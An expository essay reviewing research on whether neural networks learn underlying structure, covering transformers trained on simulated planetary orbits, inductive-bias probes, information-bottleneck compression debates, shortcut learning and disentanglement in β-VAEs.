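In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones, without building in the geometry. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations. They turned each coordinate into a token by assigning it to one of 7,000 numbered bins, so the transformer could predict positions the way a language model predicts words. The transformer had 109 million parameters, or one for every 183 tokens in the data, which is far too few to store each position separately.

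On solar systems it had never seen, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet doesn't move. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the transformer had learned something like Newton's law of gravitation. Under this law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a new task) to predict the force at each point of an orbit. They began with our solar system and gave the network 1% of the true forces. It predicted the rest poorly.

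They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas. One of them was

F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)

Another was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance doesn't appear at all. None of the five resembled Newton's law.

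A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so nobody could work out m₁ from the positions. This need not make the test unfair, because Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test orbit in the training set, which in principle fixes the masses' contribution. In the experiment on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses altogether. And when they trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which does weaken with distance, but far too quickly.

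For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The oracle had no built-in physics. It stored its training examples and predicted the force in a new situation from the two most similar ones. The researchers also made its task easier by choosing test points close to the training examples in these same variables. The result is still a problem for anyone who identifies understanding with compression, because the transformer compressed its examples and its predictions did not follow the law. The oracle succeeded by memorising examples because it had the right measure of similarity between them.

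### The inductive-bias probe

A network might fail on one quantity, such as force, by bad luck, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the *inductive-bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. If a network has learned a theory, it should generalise from a few new examples using the quantities that are important in that theory.

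The probe starts with a postulated *state*, the facts that matter according to the theory. For Newtonian mechanics, these are the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The researchers invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each, and compare the copies' predictions on new inputs.

The idea is easiest to follow when there are finitely many states and every answer is 0 or 1. Let φ(x) be the state of an input x, and let m(x) be the prediction of a copy fine-tuned on a randomly chosen task. The probe measures two probabilities:

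R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB is high if the copies treat inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB is high if they distinguish inputs with different states. Both measures are needed because a network that gives the same output for every input has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

For orbits, where states vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks with 100 examples each. Every answer was a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state. They checked whether the fine-tuned copies gave similar predictions for similar states. The copies often didn't, and they also gave similar predictions for some orbits with very different states.

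An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such a network may have learned instead. A transformer trained on records of games chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues applied the probe, the transformer was worse at telling two boards apart if they allowed the same legal moves (a D-IB of 0.46, against 0.63 for boards that allowed different ones). The network doesn't need to distinguish such boards to predict a legal move. Its representation was therefore closer to minimal for the task it was trained on, and less useful for new ones.

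A network with a low score may still have information about the board. Training on game records raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on a later task, judging which player had more pieces. The probe measures how readily a network uses the board state when it has few examples. This is close to what one would ask of a student, but it doesn't measure what the network stores.

### Changing the training

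In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the positions. Each of the 7,000 bins begins training as an unrelated list of random numbers, so bin 3,500 is no closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 10. The network has to learn the order of the bins from the data, and Liu and colleagues found that the released transformer had done so only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the learned lists had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit blurred into four clouds. Without an accurate position, the network can't accurately calculate the planet's distance from the star, let alone the force.

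They gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins, so that nearby positions had nearby values from the start. But this change let small errors build up as the network fed its own predictions back in, and the planet would eventually crash into the Sun or fly away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which forced the network to correct for errors. They also varied the context length, the number of past positions available to the network.

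Context length had a striking effect. If a planet is at position **r**(t) now and was at **r**(t − Δt) one step ago, its next position is approximately

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration **a** caused by gravity. A network with only two past positions has to calculate something like **a** to predict well. A network with 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues tested for both methods by checking whether the force and the ellipse's dimensions could be read linearly from the hidden layers.

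| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

So the same kind of network can end up with something like Newton's account or something like Kepler's, depending on how much of the past it receives. Choosing the context length is much less help than Freeborn gave his network, since it provides no information about ellipses or forces. But choosing a length of two still draws on knowledge of the answer, because Newton's law implies that two positions are enough. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem by using a single time step and one fixed star of constant strength, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position.

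Liu and colleagues describe the long-context network as a curve-fitter and the short-context one as closer to a physicist. Queloz and Beckmann, by contrast, treat Kepler's ellipses as a standard example of understanding. The disagreement is partly about the task family. If the family contains only undisturbed orbits, the ellipse does well on every part of the criterion because it is compact, matches the real shape of the orbit and is less sensitive to noise. If the family also includes a comet that passes close to Jupiter, the ellipse fails but the force law still applies. Liu and colleagues therefore expect the Newtonian network to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation and didn't test it.

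*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports the recovery of another of Kepler's laws with a different kind of training, in which a network learns to predict its own internal description of what comes next. The training data were simulated positions and velocities, with no physical labels. The researchers extracted the frequencies of patterns in the hidden layers and compared them with the orbits' sizes. Kepler's third law implies that frequency is proportional to size raised to the power −1.5, and the fitted power was −1.4991. The fit is impressively accurate, but it is weaker evidence that the network had represented the law, because the simulated orbits all obey it and any method that got each orbit's frequency right would produce the same power.

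### Changing the test

In the other main reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) left the training unchanged. They argued that the orbit transformer had encoded the force approximately and that fine-tuning had destroyed that encoding. They repeated the experiment with the network's parameters frozen, and trained a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of a hidden layer's values, to predict the force from the tenth of the network's twelve blocks of layers.

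On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the probe's accuracy depended on the processing in the network's layers. A formula fitted to the probe's predictions contained a 1/r² term and a leftover expression in r and m₂. This formula is better than those Vafa and colleagues found, but it still isn't Newton's law. The probe's average error was about 25%.

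Internò and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the deeper layers had lost some of their information about speed and distance but kept their information about mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. That may explain the result for our solar system, but it can't easily explain the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues used stars with between half and five times the Sun's mass for those.

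Neither test is enough on its own. A linear probe shows that information about the force is present in a convenient format, but not that the network uses it to predict the planet's path. Fine-tuning can also mislead. Internò and colleagues found that full fine-tuning raised the correlation with the true energy from 0.21 to 0.71 for a network that had failed to learn the physics of a simulated supernova. The fine-tuning had taught the network something new, so the higher score didn't measure what it had learned before.

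Even if Internò and colleagues are right about the orbit transformer, it doesn't fully meet the criterion. Fine-tuning changes a network's stored parameters, so it perturbs the representation itself. A physicist who spends a week working only on our solar system doesn't forget that gravity depends on distance. The transformer had a rough version of the right structure, but a small amount of further training damaged it. The training method may be partly responsible, since Internò and colleagues got a correlation of 0.65 when they fine-tuned only the last layer.

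## Image classifiers that discard irrelevant detail

Fine-tuning seems to have erased information that the orbit transformer needed to calculate forces, but an image classifier should discard most of the information it receives. A network that opens a gate for cats doesn't need information about the collar, the lighting or the direction the animal is facing. Tamir and Shech's second factor, information relevance, requires the network to discard such details and keep what is relevant to its task. They propose measuring this with information theory.

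The starting point is entropy, H(x), the average number of bits it takes to specify x. One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(x|h) is the average number of bits that somebody who already knows h still needs. The *mutual information* between x and h is the difference:

I(x;h) = H(x) − H(x|h)

The mutual information between x and h is the amount by which learning h reduces one's uncertainty about x. It equals H(x) if h is an exact copy of x and zero if h is independent of x.

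### Sufficiency and minimality

Let x be a picture, y its label, and h the values in one hidden layer. The layer gets all its information about the label from the picture, so it can't contain more than the picture does. It is *sufficient* if it contains as much, meaning H(y|h) = H(y|x). The *minimal* representation is the sufficient one with the lowest I(x;h). Real layers only approximate these ideals, and the two conflict in practice because discarding any detail of the picture risks losing information about the label.

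The *information bottleneck*, a method that Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 1999, sets a price on this trade-off. In the form that Tamir and Shech use, the best representation minimises

H(y|h) + βI(x;h)

The first term is the remaining uncertainty about the label, and the second is β times the number of bits kept about the picture. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) proposed this method for analysing deep networks. Its formula multiplies the label information by β instead, so a high β there corresponds to a low β here.

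Suppose a picture contains only four bits, each as likely to be 0 as 1 and independent of the others. One records whether the animal is a cat. The other three record which way it faces, whether it wears a collar and whether the light is on. These three are nuisances, because they vary from picture to picture but carry no information about the label.

| What the layer keeps | Bits kept about the picture | Bits missing about the label | Bits missing about the direction | Objective at β = 0.1 |
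|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Label and direction | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Direction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The first three codes are sufficient, but only the third is minimal. It has the lowest score as long as β is below 1. Above 1, the penalty for keeping a bit outweighs its benefit, so the best layer keeps no information, just as having no model of the planets was best when λ was high enough.

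None of these numbers depends on how the layer arranges what it keeps. Suppose we number the 16 possible pictures at random and the layer stores only the number. It still has all 4 bits and scores 0.4, but the next layer would need a 16-entry list to look up which numbers mean "cat". Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, acknowledge that no such reshuffling changes mutual information. The bottleneck can therefore measure the relevance of information, but not the organisation that Tamir and Shech's third factor requires.

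### A new question for the minimal code

Now suppose the classifier must also tell which way the animal is facing. With the layer that kept only the label, it can get at most 50% accuracy on this task. Retraining the later layers won't help, because they can't recover what an earlier layer dropped. With the full copy, it can be right every time. A layer needs to keep at least 2 bits to support both tasks, so a code that is minimal for one task family can be too small for a slightly larger one.

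The Othello transformer, which tended to blur boards that allowed the same moves, came close to this situation. Engineers face the same problem whenever they train a network on one task and reuse its layers for others. Tamir and Shech acknowledge in a note that for such networks "only the relevant" information may have to be relaxed to "mostly", and that minimality for one task may have to be traded for usefulness on others. This concession is awkward because success on new types of task is part of their first factor and minimality is part of their second, so a network can gain on one by losing on the other. They give no rule for deciding which loss is worse.

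### Why small codes ignore nuisances

The case for minimality is strongest when the task stays the same and only nuisances change. Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto proved in 2018 that a sufficient representation becomes less sensitive to nuisances as I(x;h) falls. The proof is short. Let n be a nuisance, independent of the label y. The layer learns about y and n only through x, so

I(x;h) ≥ I(h;n) + I(h;y|n) ≥ I(h;n) + I(h;y)

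The second step holds because y and n are independent, so knowing n can't make h less informative about y. If h is sufficient, I(h;y) equals I(x;y), and therefore

I(h;n) ≤ I(x;h) − I(x;y)

The information a layer holds about nuisances therefore cannot exceed the number of bits it keeps beyond those it needs. In the toy case, the limit is 4 − 1 = 3 bits for the full copy and 1 − 1 = 0 for the minimal code. Achille and Soatto also trained networks on images partly covered by irrelevant objects. When they put more weight on minimality, the networks kept less information about these objects as their test performance approached its best.

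These experiments rewarded minimality directly. Most classifiers are trained just to reduce errors, so the inequality helps explain their behaviour only if that training also makes I(x;h) small.

### The compression phase

Tishby and Zaslavsky had a theoretical reason to expect compression. Estimates based on n training examples can overstate how much information a layer carries about the label, and the possible error grows in proportion to K/√n, where K ≈ 2^I(x;h) is the effective number of different codes. Each additional bit doubles K, so keeping the same guarantee takes four times as many examples. In the toy case, the full copy has 16 codes and the minimal code has 2, so the copy needs 64 times as many examples. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation. Their bound gives a reason to want compression but doesn't show that it is necessary, because the bound covers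 the worst case and a network with a poor guarantee may still generalise well.

Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks learn to compress their inputs without being explicitly trained to. Their inputs were 12 binary digits that marked points on a sphere, giving 4,096 patterns, and rotating the sphere didn't change the correct label. Grouping patterns that are rotations of each other gives 64 groups, which take at most 6 bits to specify, so at least half of the information in the input was irrelevant to the label. They trained 50 networks and estimated how much information each layer held about the input and the label during training. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second stage the compression phase, attributed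 it to the randomness of training on a few examples at a time, and thought it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

They also found that networks trained on only 5% of the patterns still compressed, but lost much of their information about the label as they did so.

### Why the measurements were misleading

A more basic problem is that mutual information can hardly change in networks like these. Without added noise, a network always turns the same input into the same hidden values. As long as each of the 4,096 patterns produces different values, the values identify the pattern, so I(x;h) is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, I(x;h) is generally infinite, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits, which can encode any amount of detail. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow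 in Deep Neural Networks* that this applies to units such as tanh, whose output always rises with their input. The fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured therefore can't have been in mutual information.

They had measured a rounded version of the hidden values. A tanh unit's output lies between −1 and 1, and they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only the bin. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, use a single unit to explain how rounding can create compression. The unit multiplies an input x by a weight w and outputs tanh(wx), where x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When w = 1, about 9% of inputs fall in the two outermost bins. When w = 10, as it might be after long training, about 87% do. For most inputs, the bin then shows only whether x was positive or negative, so the rounded information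 falls towards 1 bit. The unit itself has lost no information, because its exact output still determines x.

Saxe and colleagues then replaced tanh with the more common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative totals and has no upper limit. The compression phase disappeared, but the networks still generalised well. When the researchers removed the randomness from training by using every example for each adjustment, tanh networks compressed much as before. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed substantially while overfitting.

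In another experiment, which bears more directly on nuisances, they gave a network 30 inputs that mattered and 70 that contributed only noise. The network's total information about the input rose throughout training, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning the task. This is compatible with Achille and Soatto's inequality, which only sets an upper limit. A layer can therefore become better at ignoring nuisances while I(x;h) goes up, so the total is a poor substitute for measuring the layer's information about the nuisances.

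Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding a small amount of random noise to every hidden unit. On handwritten digits, a network made about 50 errors without noise, about 51 with a modest amount and 2,200 with a large amount. They found that information about the input falls when pictures with the same label move closer together in the hidden layer. In their smallest example, a single unit receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and must separate 3 from the other numbers. If its four outputs can be distinguished despite the noise, it transmits 2 bits. If the outputs for the first three numbers merge, it transmits only 0.81 bits, which is exactly the information needed for the label. On this interpretation, the clustering in the earlier experiments was real, but researchers mistook it for a loss of information.

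This reinterpretation fits the view of Tamir and Shech, who treat clustering as one sign of disentanglement (the encoding of independently varying factors in separate parts or directions of a representation). Clustering also makes classification more robust, since a small shift in the hidden values leaves a picture among others with the same label. But a tight enough cluster makes the representations of all cats nearly the same, which again helps only if nobody needs information about individual cats. Tighter clustering doesn't always help with the original task either. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes networks that generalise better when training prevents tight clustering.

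### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about the compression phase. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) treats it as a real shift from memorisation to abstraction. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts the objection from ReLU networks, but redefines the bottleneck and then finds compression phases with five types of unit. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that the inconsistent measurements undermine the bottleneck as a causal explanation of generalisation. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) extends the bottleneck approach to language models.

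In the cleanest recent test, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. Ten of these units can form 1,024 patterns, so the layer can hold at most 10 bits, and the mutual information is finite without rounding or noise. Even so, 10,000 test pictures give reliable estimates only for layers of up to about ten units. An earlier study used layers of 20 units, which have over a million possible patterns.

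Most of the networks compressed the input, often ending with at least a quarter less information about it than they had at their peak. In one design trained on handwritten digits, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, as if it had reduced each picture to one of ten patterns, one per digit. This is close to the minimal code of the toy case.

However, networks that compressed more were not reliably more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger report 19 correlations between the information a layer kept and the network's accuracy. Networks that kept less were significantly less accurate in 12 cases and more accurate in four, with no clear relationship in the other three. Even on the same set of small colour photographs, keeping less went with higher accuracy in one design (a rank correlation of −0.64) and with lower accuracy in a narrower variant (0.49).

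These counts somewhat exaggerate the case against compression. Four of the 12 come from designs that varied one layer's width from ten units down to two, and two binary units can't distinguish ten classes. Two more come from layers too wide for reliable estimates. But Nothnagel and Geiger's explanation applies well beyond these networks. A layer can get smaller by dropping either irrelevant or necessary information, and the number of bits is the same either way.

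All these networks are small. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied nine full-sized image classifiers with a different measure. They tried to reconstruct the small patches that each layer reads from the layer's output, using a linear formula. Among layers that combine neighbouring positions, the share of the variation they could recover fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last in seven of the nine networks, as one would expect if deeper layers discard more. But layers with random weights lost information too, so much of the loss came from the design of the layers. Across the nine networks and four others trained on smaller pictures, trained weights kept less information than random ones in 10 of 13 cases, and the average difference was never much more than 10 percentage points.

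Spiridonov and colleagues also compared networks trained to sort pictures into 10 classes with networks trained to sort them into 100. In one design, they could reconstruct 98% of the variation that reached the last layer in the 10-class network and 75% in the 100-class network. Random weights gave almost the same gap, so the difference must come from what reaches the layer. Most likely, a network with only ten classes has already reduced its pictures to a few simple differences, which are easy to reconstruct. If so, the amount of detail that survives depends on how many distinctions the task requires, as it does in the toy case. However, the measure can't show whether the lost detail was irrelevant.

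Tamir and Shech's criterion requires only that a trained network keep the relevant information and ignore the rest, whether or not it learned to do so in a separate compression phase. However, the experiments undermine the use of a low I(x;h) by itself as evidence of understanding. It is evidence only if the network also retains the information about the label.

### Compression onto the wrong feature

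A network can also keep enough information about the label in its training pictures by relying on the wrong feature, such as an animal's usual background. Computer scientists call this *shortcut learning*. Suppose most of the cats in a training set are on sofas and most of the other animals are outdoors, so that the background matches the label in 95% of the pictures. The animal's shape is harder to make out, and the network reads it correctly only 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the bottleneck gives these results:

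| What the layer keeps | Bits kept about the picture | Bits missing about the label | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Shape | 1 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Both | 1.58 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

When the penalty β on each bit is small, the best layer keeps both features. Once β exceeds about 0.2, the best layer keeps only the background. If the network then sees cats and other animals outdoors as often as on sofas, classifying by background is right half the time, while classifying by shape would still have been right 90% of the time. So a stronger preference for minimality can make a classifier more brittle. Predictions from the layer with both features would also follow the background when the two disagree, because the background was more reliable in training, but later layers could still use the shape.

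Achille and Soatto's inequality doesn't rule out this shortcut, because it applies only to nuisances, which carry no information about the label, and in these pictures the background carries 0.71 bits. The background becomes a nuisance only when the pictures include enough cats outdoors. The definition of a real pattern that Freeborn adopts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett doesn't exclude the shortcut either, because it requires only a description that compresses the data and supports predictions clearly better than chance. An investigator has to measure sufficiency over a task family that includes cats in unusual places to rule out the shortcut.

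### The cat gate

The heat sensor at Tamir and Shech's imaginary cat gate relies on a shortcut of this kind, detecting a cat's warmth but not a mouse's. If only cats and mice visit the gate, in equal numbers, the sensor's single bit is both sufficient and minimal, and no representation could score better on the bottleneck. The image network probably keeps more than one bit, and the human gatekeeper keeps far more, including the last cat's ginger fur and torn ear. For these visitors, ranking the three by minimality reverses the order Tamir and Shech want.

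The gatekeepers return to their original order when cat-sized dogs replace half of the mice. The sensor now opens the gate for three quarters of the visitors. A third of those it admits are dogs, and its output lacks 0.69 of the 1 bit of information about the label. A network that separates dogs from cats loses almost none of that information. It ranks ahead of the sensor because it is sufficient for a wider range of visitors. Minimality can at most help to choose between gatekeepers that are already sufficient, and even then it would favour the network over the person.

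Tamir and Shech could reply that the person's extra memories serve other tasks, such as returning a lost cat to its owner, and that a fair comparison would count only what she uses at the gate. They also give a reason for preferring the network that doesn't depend on counting bits. The sensor turns one yes-or-no signal into another, so there is little in it to examine. An investigator can look inside the network to see which features it ignores and which it separates, and this helps to predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar animal. Tests alone may not reveal this, because a network that recognised cats by the garden path behind them might pass the same ones as a network that recognised their shape.

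Tamir and Shech give three reasons for asking whether a network is closer to understanding than a heat sensor, a comparison some philosophers would reject on the grounds that only something with a mind can understand. First, computer scientists already say that their systems understand, and the factors provide a way to check whether this has a technical basis or merely reflects the human habit of seeing minds in machines. Second, a system might have some aspects of understanding and lack others. Third, assuming from the outset that understanding requires a mind risks begging the question about machines, since evidence about their understanding might help settle whether they have minds.

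The second reason is the most persuasive. Someone who thinks understanding requires a mind can still agree that the network is more like the human gatekeeper than the sensor is in what it extracts from a picture. The third reason is weaker because a critic may have independent grounds for requiring a mind, such as the view that understanding involves a conscious grasp of how things fit together. For that critic, making the network's representation more sufficient or minimal would not bring it closer to understanding, though it could make the network a much better gatekeeper.

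## Image generators that separate factors

Mutual information can't measure organisation, so Tamir and Shech measure structure by disentanglement. They illustrate it with pictures of chairs that a network generates from a short list of numbers. Changing one number rotates the chair, changing another makes it larger, and changing a third gives it different legs, while the rest of the chair stays the same.

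The choice is sensible for chairs because the list has a part for each way chairs vary. A network with such a list could apply what it has learned about legs to a chair at any angle. Tamir and Shech add that more compression generally brings more disentanglement. If they are right, there is a reason for minimality and structure to occur together.

### How a β-VAE works

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey et al., 2017) introduced a network that generates chairs of this kind without labels for angle, size or legs. The network is a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE) and processes each picture in four steps.

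1. An encoder reads the picture, for example 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, and produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of a few *latents*, the numbers on the list. One version has ten latents.
2. The network draws a value z = μ + σε for each latent, where ε is random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.
3. A decoder turns these values back into a picture.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the total

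reconstruction error + β Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The sum over the latents penalises stored information. A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture is pure noise, and its penalty is zero. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 stands out from the noise, and its penalty is 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. The penalty averaged over the pictures is an upper limit on the information the latents transmit. The β-VAE is therefore an information bottleneck trained to reproduce the picture. With β = 1 it is an ordinary VAE, and a higher β penalises each bit more heavily.

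Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggest why this pressure might separate factors. Because of the noise, the decoder sometimes confuses pictures that have neighbouring values, and the resulting errors are smallest if those pictures look alike. This favours giving similar pictures neighbouring values, but such an arrangement can still mix the factors. The second part of their explanation is that some factors affect more pixels than others and so should be stored more precisely.

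Suppose position must be accurate to about 0.1 and size to about 0.5, where both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Two latents that store them separately need log₂(1/0.1) + log₂(1/0.5) = 3.3 + 1 = 4.3 bits. If each latent is an equal mixture of position and size, noise in either one blurs the position, so both must be precise and the total rises to 6.6 bits. The penalty is therefore lower when the factors are stored separately. But if both factors need the same precision, mixing them takes no extra bits.

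Burgess and colleagues gradually raised the number of bits available for encoding pictures of simple shapes. At about 4.5 bits, the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Its size appeared by about 10.5 bits, its identity by 22 and its rotation by 34. However, the researchers had supplied the true factors already separated, so the experiment shows which factors are worth storing first, but it does not show that a network would separate them by itself.

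### What the scores count

Higgins and colleagues built a data set of 737,280 pictures, with every combination of three shapes, 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 angles. To score a network, they choose one factor, such as size, and generate pairs of pictures that share its value but otherwise vary at random. They encode both pictures, take the absolute difference in each latent, and average over many pairs. If one latent encodes size alone, its average difference will be close to zero. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor the pairs shared, and its accuracy is the score. The β-VAE scored 99.23% with β = 4, and the ordinary VAE scored 61.58%.

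This score can be generous, because the classifier can combine several latents to identify a factor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a stricter one, the *mutual information gap*. For each factor, they find the latent that carries the most information about it and subtract the information in the runner-up. They divide this gap by the factor's entropy and average over the factors. For example, if chairs are either wide or narrow and have either straight or curved legs, with all four kinds equally common, three codes score as follows:

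| What the latents store | Gap for width | Gap for legs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width; legs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Width; width again; legs | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whether the chair is "wide and straight" or "narrow and curved", as opposed to the other two kinds; legs | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The code with a spare copy of the width separates the factors perfectly, but it scores no better than the code that scrambles them. Chen and colleagues intend this because they want the score to reward compactness too. But this means that part of the link between compression and disentanglement comes from how the score is defined. The score would also penalize Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE for storing a shape's angle in two latents, much like a sine and a cosine, although this is a sensible way to store a quantity that repeats after a full turn.

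Chen and colleagues also split the β-VAE's penalty into three terms. The first is the total information that the latents contain about the picture. The second, the *total correlation*, measures how much the latents depend on each other. The third keeps each latent's distribution close to a bell curve. They built a network that put extra weight only on the total correlation. It achieved larger gaps than the β-VAE and found two more properties of chairs, their material and the rotation of swivel legs. Removing the penalty on total information hardly changed the results.

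The experiments weaken, or at least narrow, Tamir and Shech's claim that compression brings disentanglement. Total correlation is a kind of redundancy, so the results support a connection between structure and low redundancy, but reducing redundancy is different from storing less. Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement rises with β at first and then falls, because a network that lacks the capacity to store every factor mixes them.

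### Rotated factors

Even low redundancy doesn't guarantee the right factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find them from unlabelled pictures unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

The simplest case uses bell curves. Suppose chairs differ only in width w and height h, which vary independently around an average of zero with the same spread. Define

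u = (w + h)/√2 and v = (w − h)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A round cloud of points looks the same after a rotation, so u and v are also independent bell curves with the same spread. A generator that receives u and v can recover w = (u + v)/√2 and h = (u − v)/√2 and draw the same chair as a generator that receives w and h. The two generators produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so nobody could tell from the pictures which one had made them. But changing u alone makes the chair both wider and taller, so the generator that receives u and v no longer has separate inputs for width and height.

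The theorem covers any set of two or more independent, continuous factors. If they don't follow bell curves, one can stretch each until it does, rotate them all, and reverse the stretching. Description length hardly helps to tell the original generator from the rotated one either, because both leave the same L(D|M) and the rotation adds at most a few numbers to L(M).

The numbers w and h are also not obviously the better description. The number u measures overall size and v measures proportions, so a furniture maker who enlarges a design changes only u. Whether a code separates the factors depends on which changes the task family contains.

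A method can still succeed if its assumptions fit the data. The β-VAE adds independent noise to each latent, which favors separating position from size when one needs more precision than the other. Locatello and colleagues tested how well such assumptions work in practice by training more than 12,000 networks, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points on each of seven data sets. They scored the networks with six measures.

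The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Researchers without labels also had no reliable way to recognise a good network. Settings that did well on one measure and data set, when applied to a different measure and data set, matched or beat a randomly chosen network 54.9% of the time, little better than chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

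Locatello and colleagues also asked whether disentanglement makes later learning easier. They measured the ratio of a classifier's accuracy after 100 labelled examples to its accuracy after 10,000, and higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably go with a higher ratio. They warn against reading too much into this, because few of their networks were reliably disentangled.

### Information that picks out the factors

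Several kinds of extra information can rule out the rotated code. Labels do so directly, since a few chairs with known widths show which direction in the code is width. Pairs of pictures that share a factor also help. If two chairs have the same width but different heights, w is the same for both, while u and v both differ. An intervention, such as sawing a piece off the legs, changes h but not w.

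Changes over time can help separate factors without labels. Suppose a film shows a chair whose width w and height h drift independently, with correlations between consecutive frames of 0.9 for width and 0.5 for height. Then w doesn't help predict the next frame's h. But u has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 with the next frame's v, which shows that u and v are mixtures. If width and height had the same correlation between frames, u would be uncorrelated with the next frame's v, and the film wouldn't help.

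Training on several tasks is another source of information, especially relevant to Tamir and Shech, who count success on new tasks as evidence of understanding. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) consider a system that receives a series of noisy observations of a point and must determine which side of each of several lines it lies on. They prove that if there are at least as many independent lines as coordinates, any system that gives the best possible probabilities for all the lines must encode an estimate of the point's coordinates.

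The proof relies on the noise. With t observations whose noise has standard deviation σ, a probability p that the point lies above a line corresponds to an estimated distance of

(σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p is 84%, the point is about one unit of σ/√t above the line, and if p is 50%, it is on the line. The point's distances from two crossing lines determine its position in a plane. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of the line the point is on.

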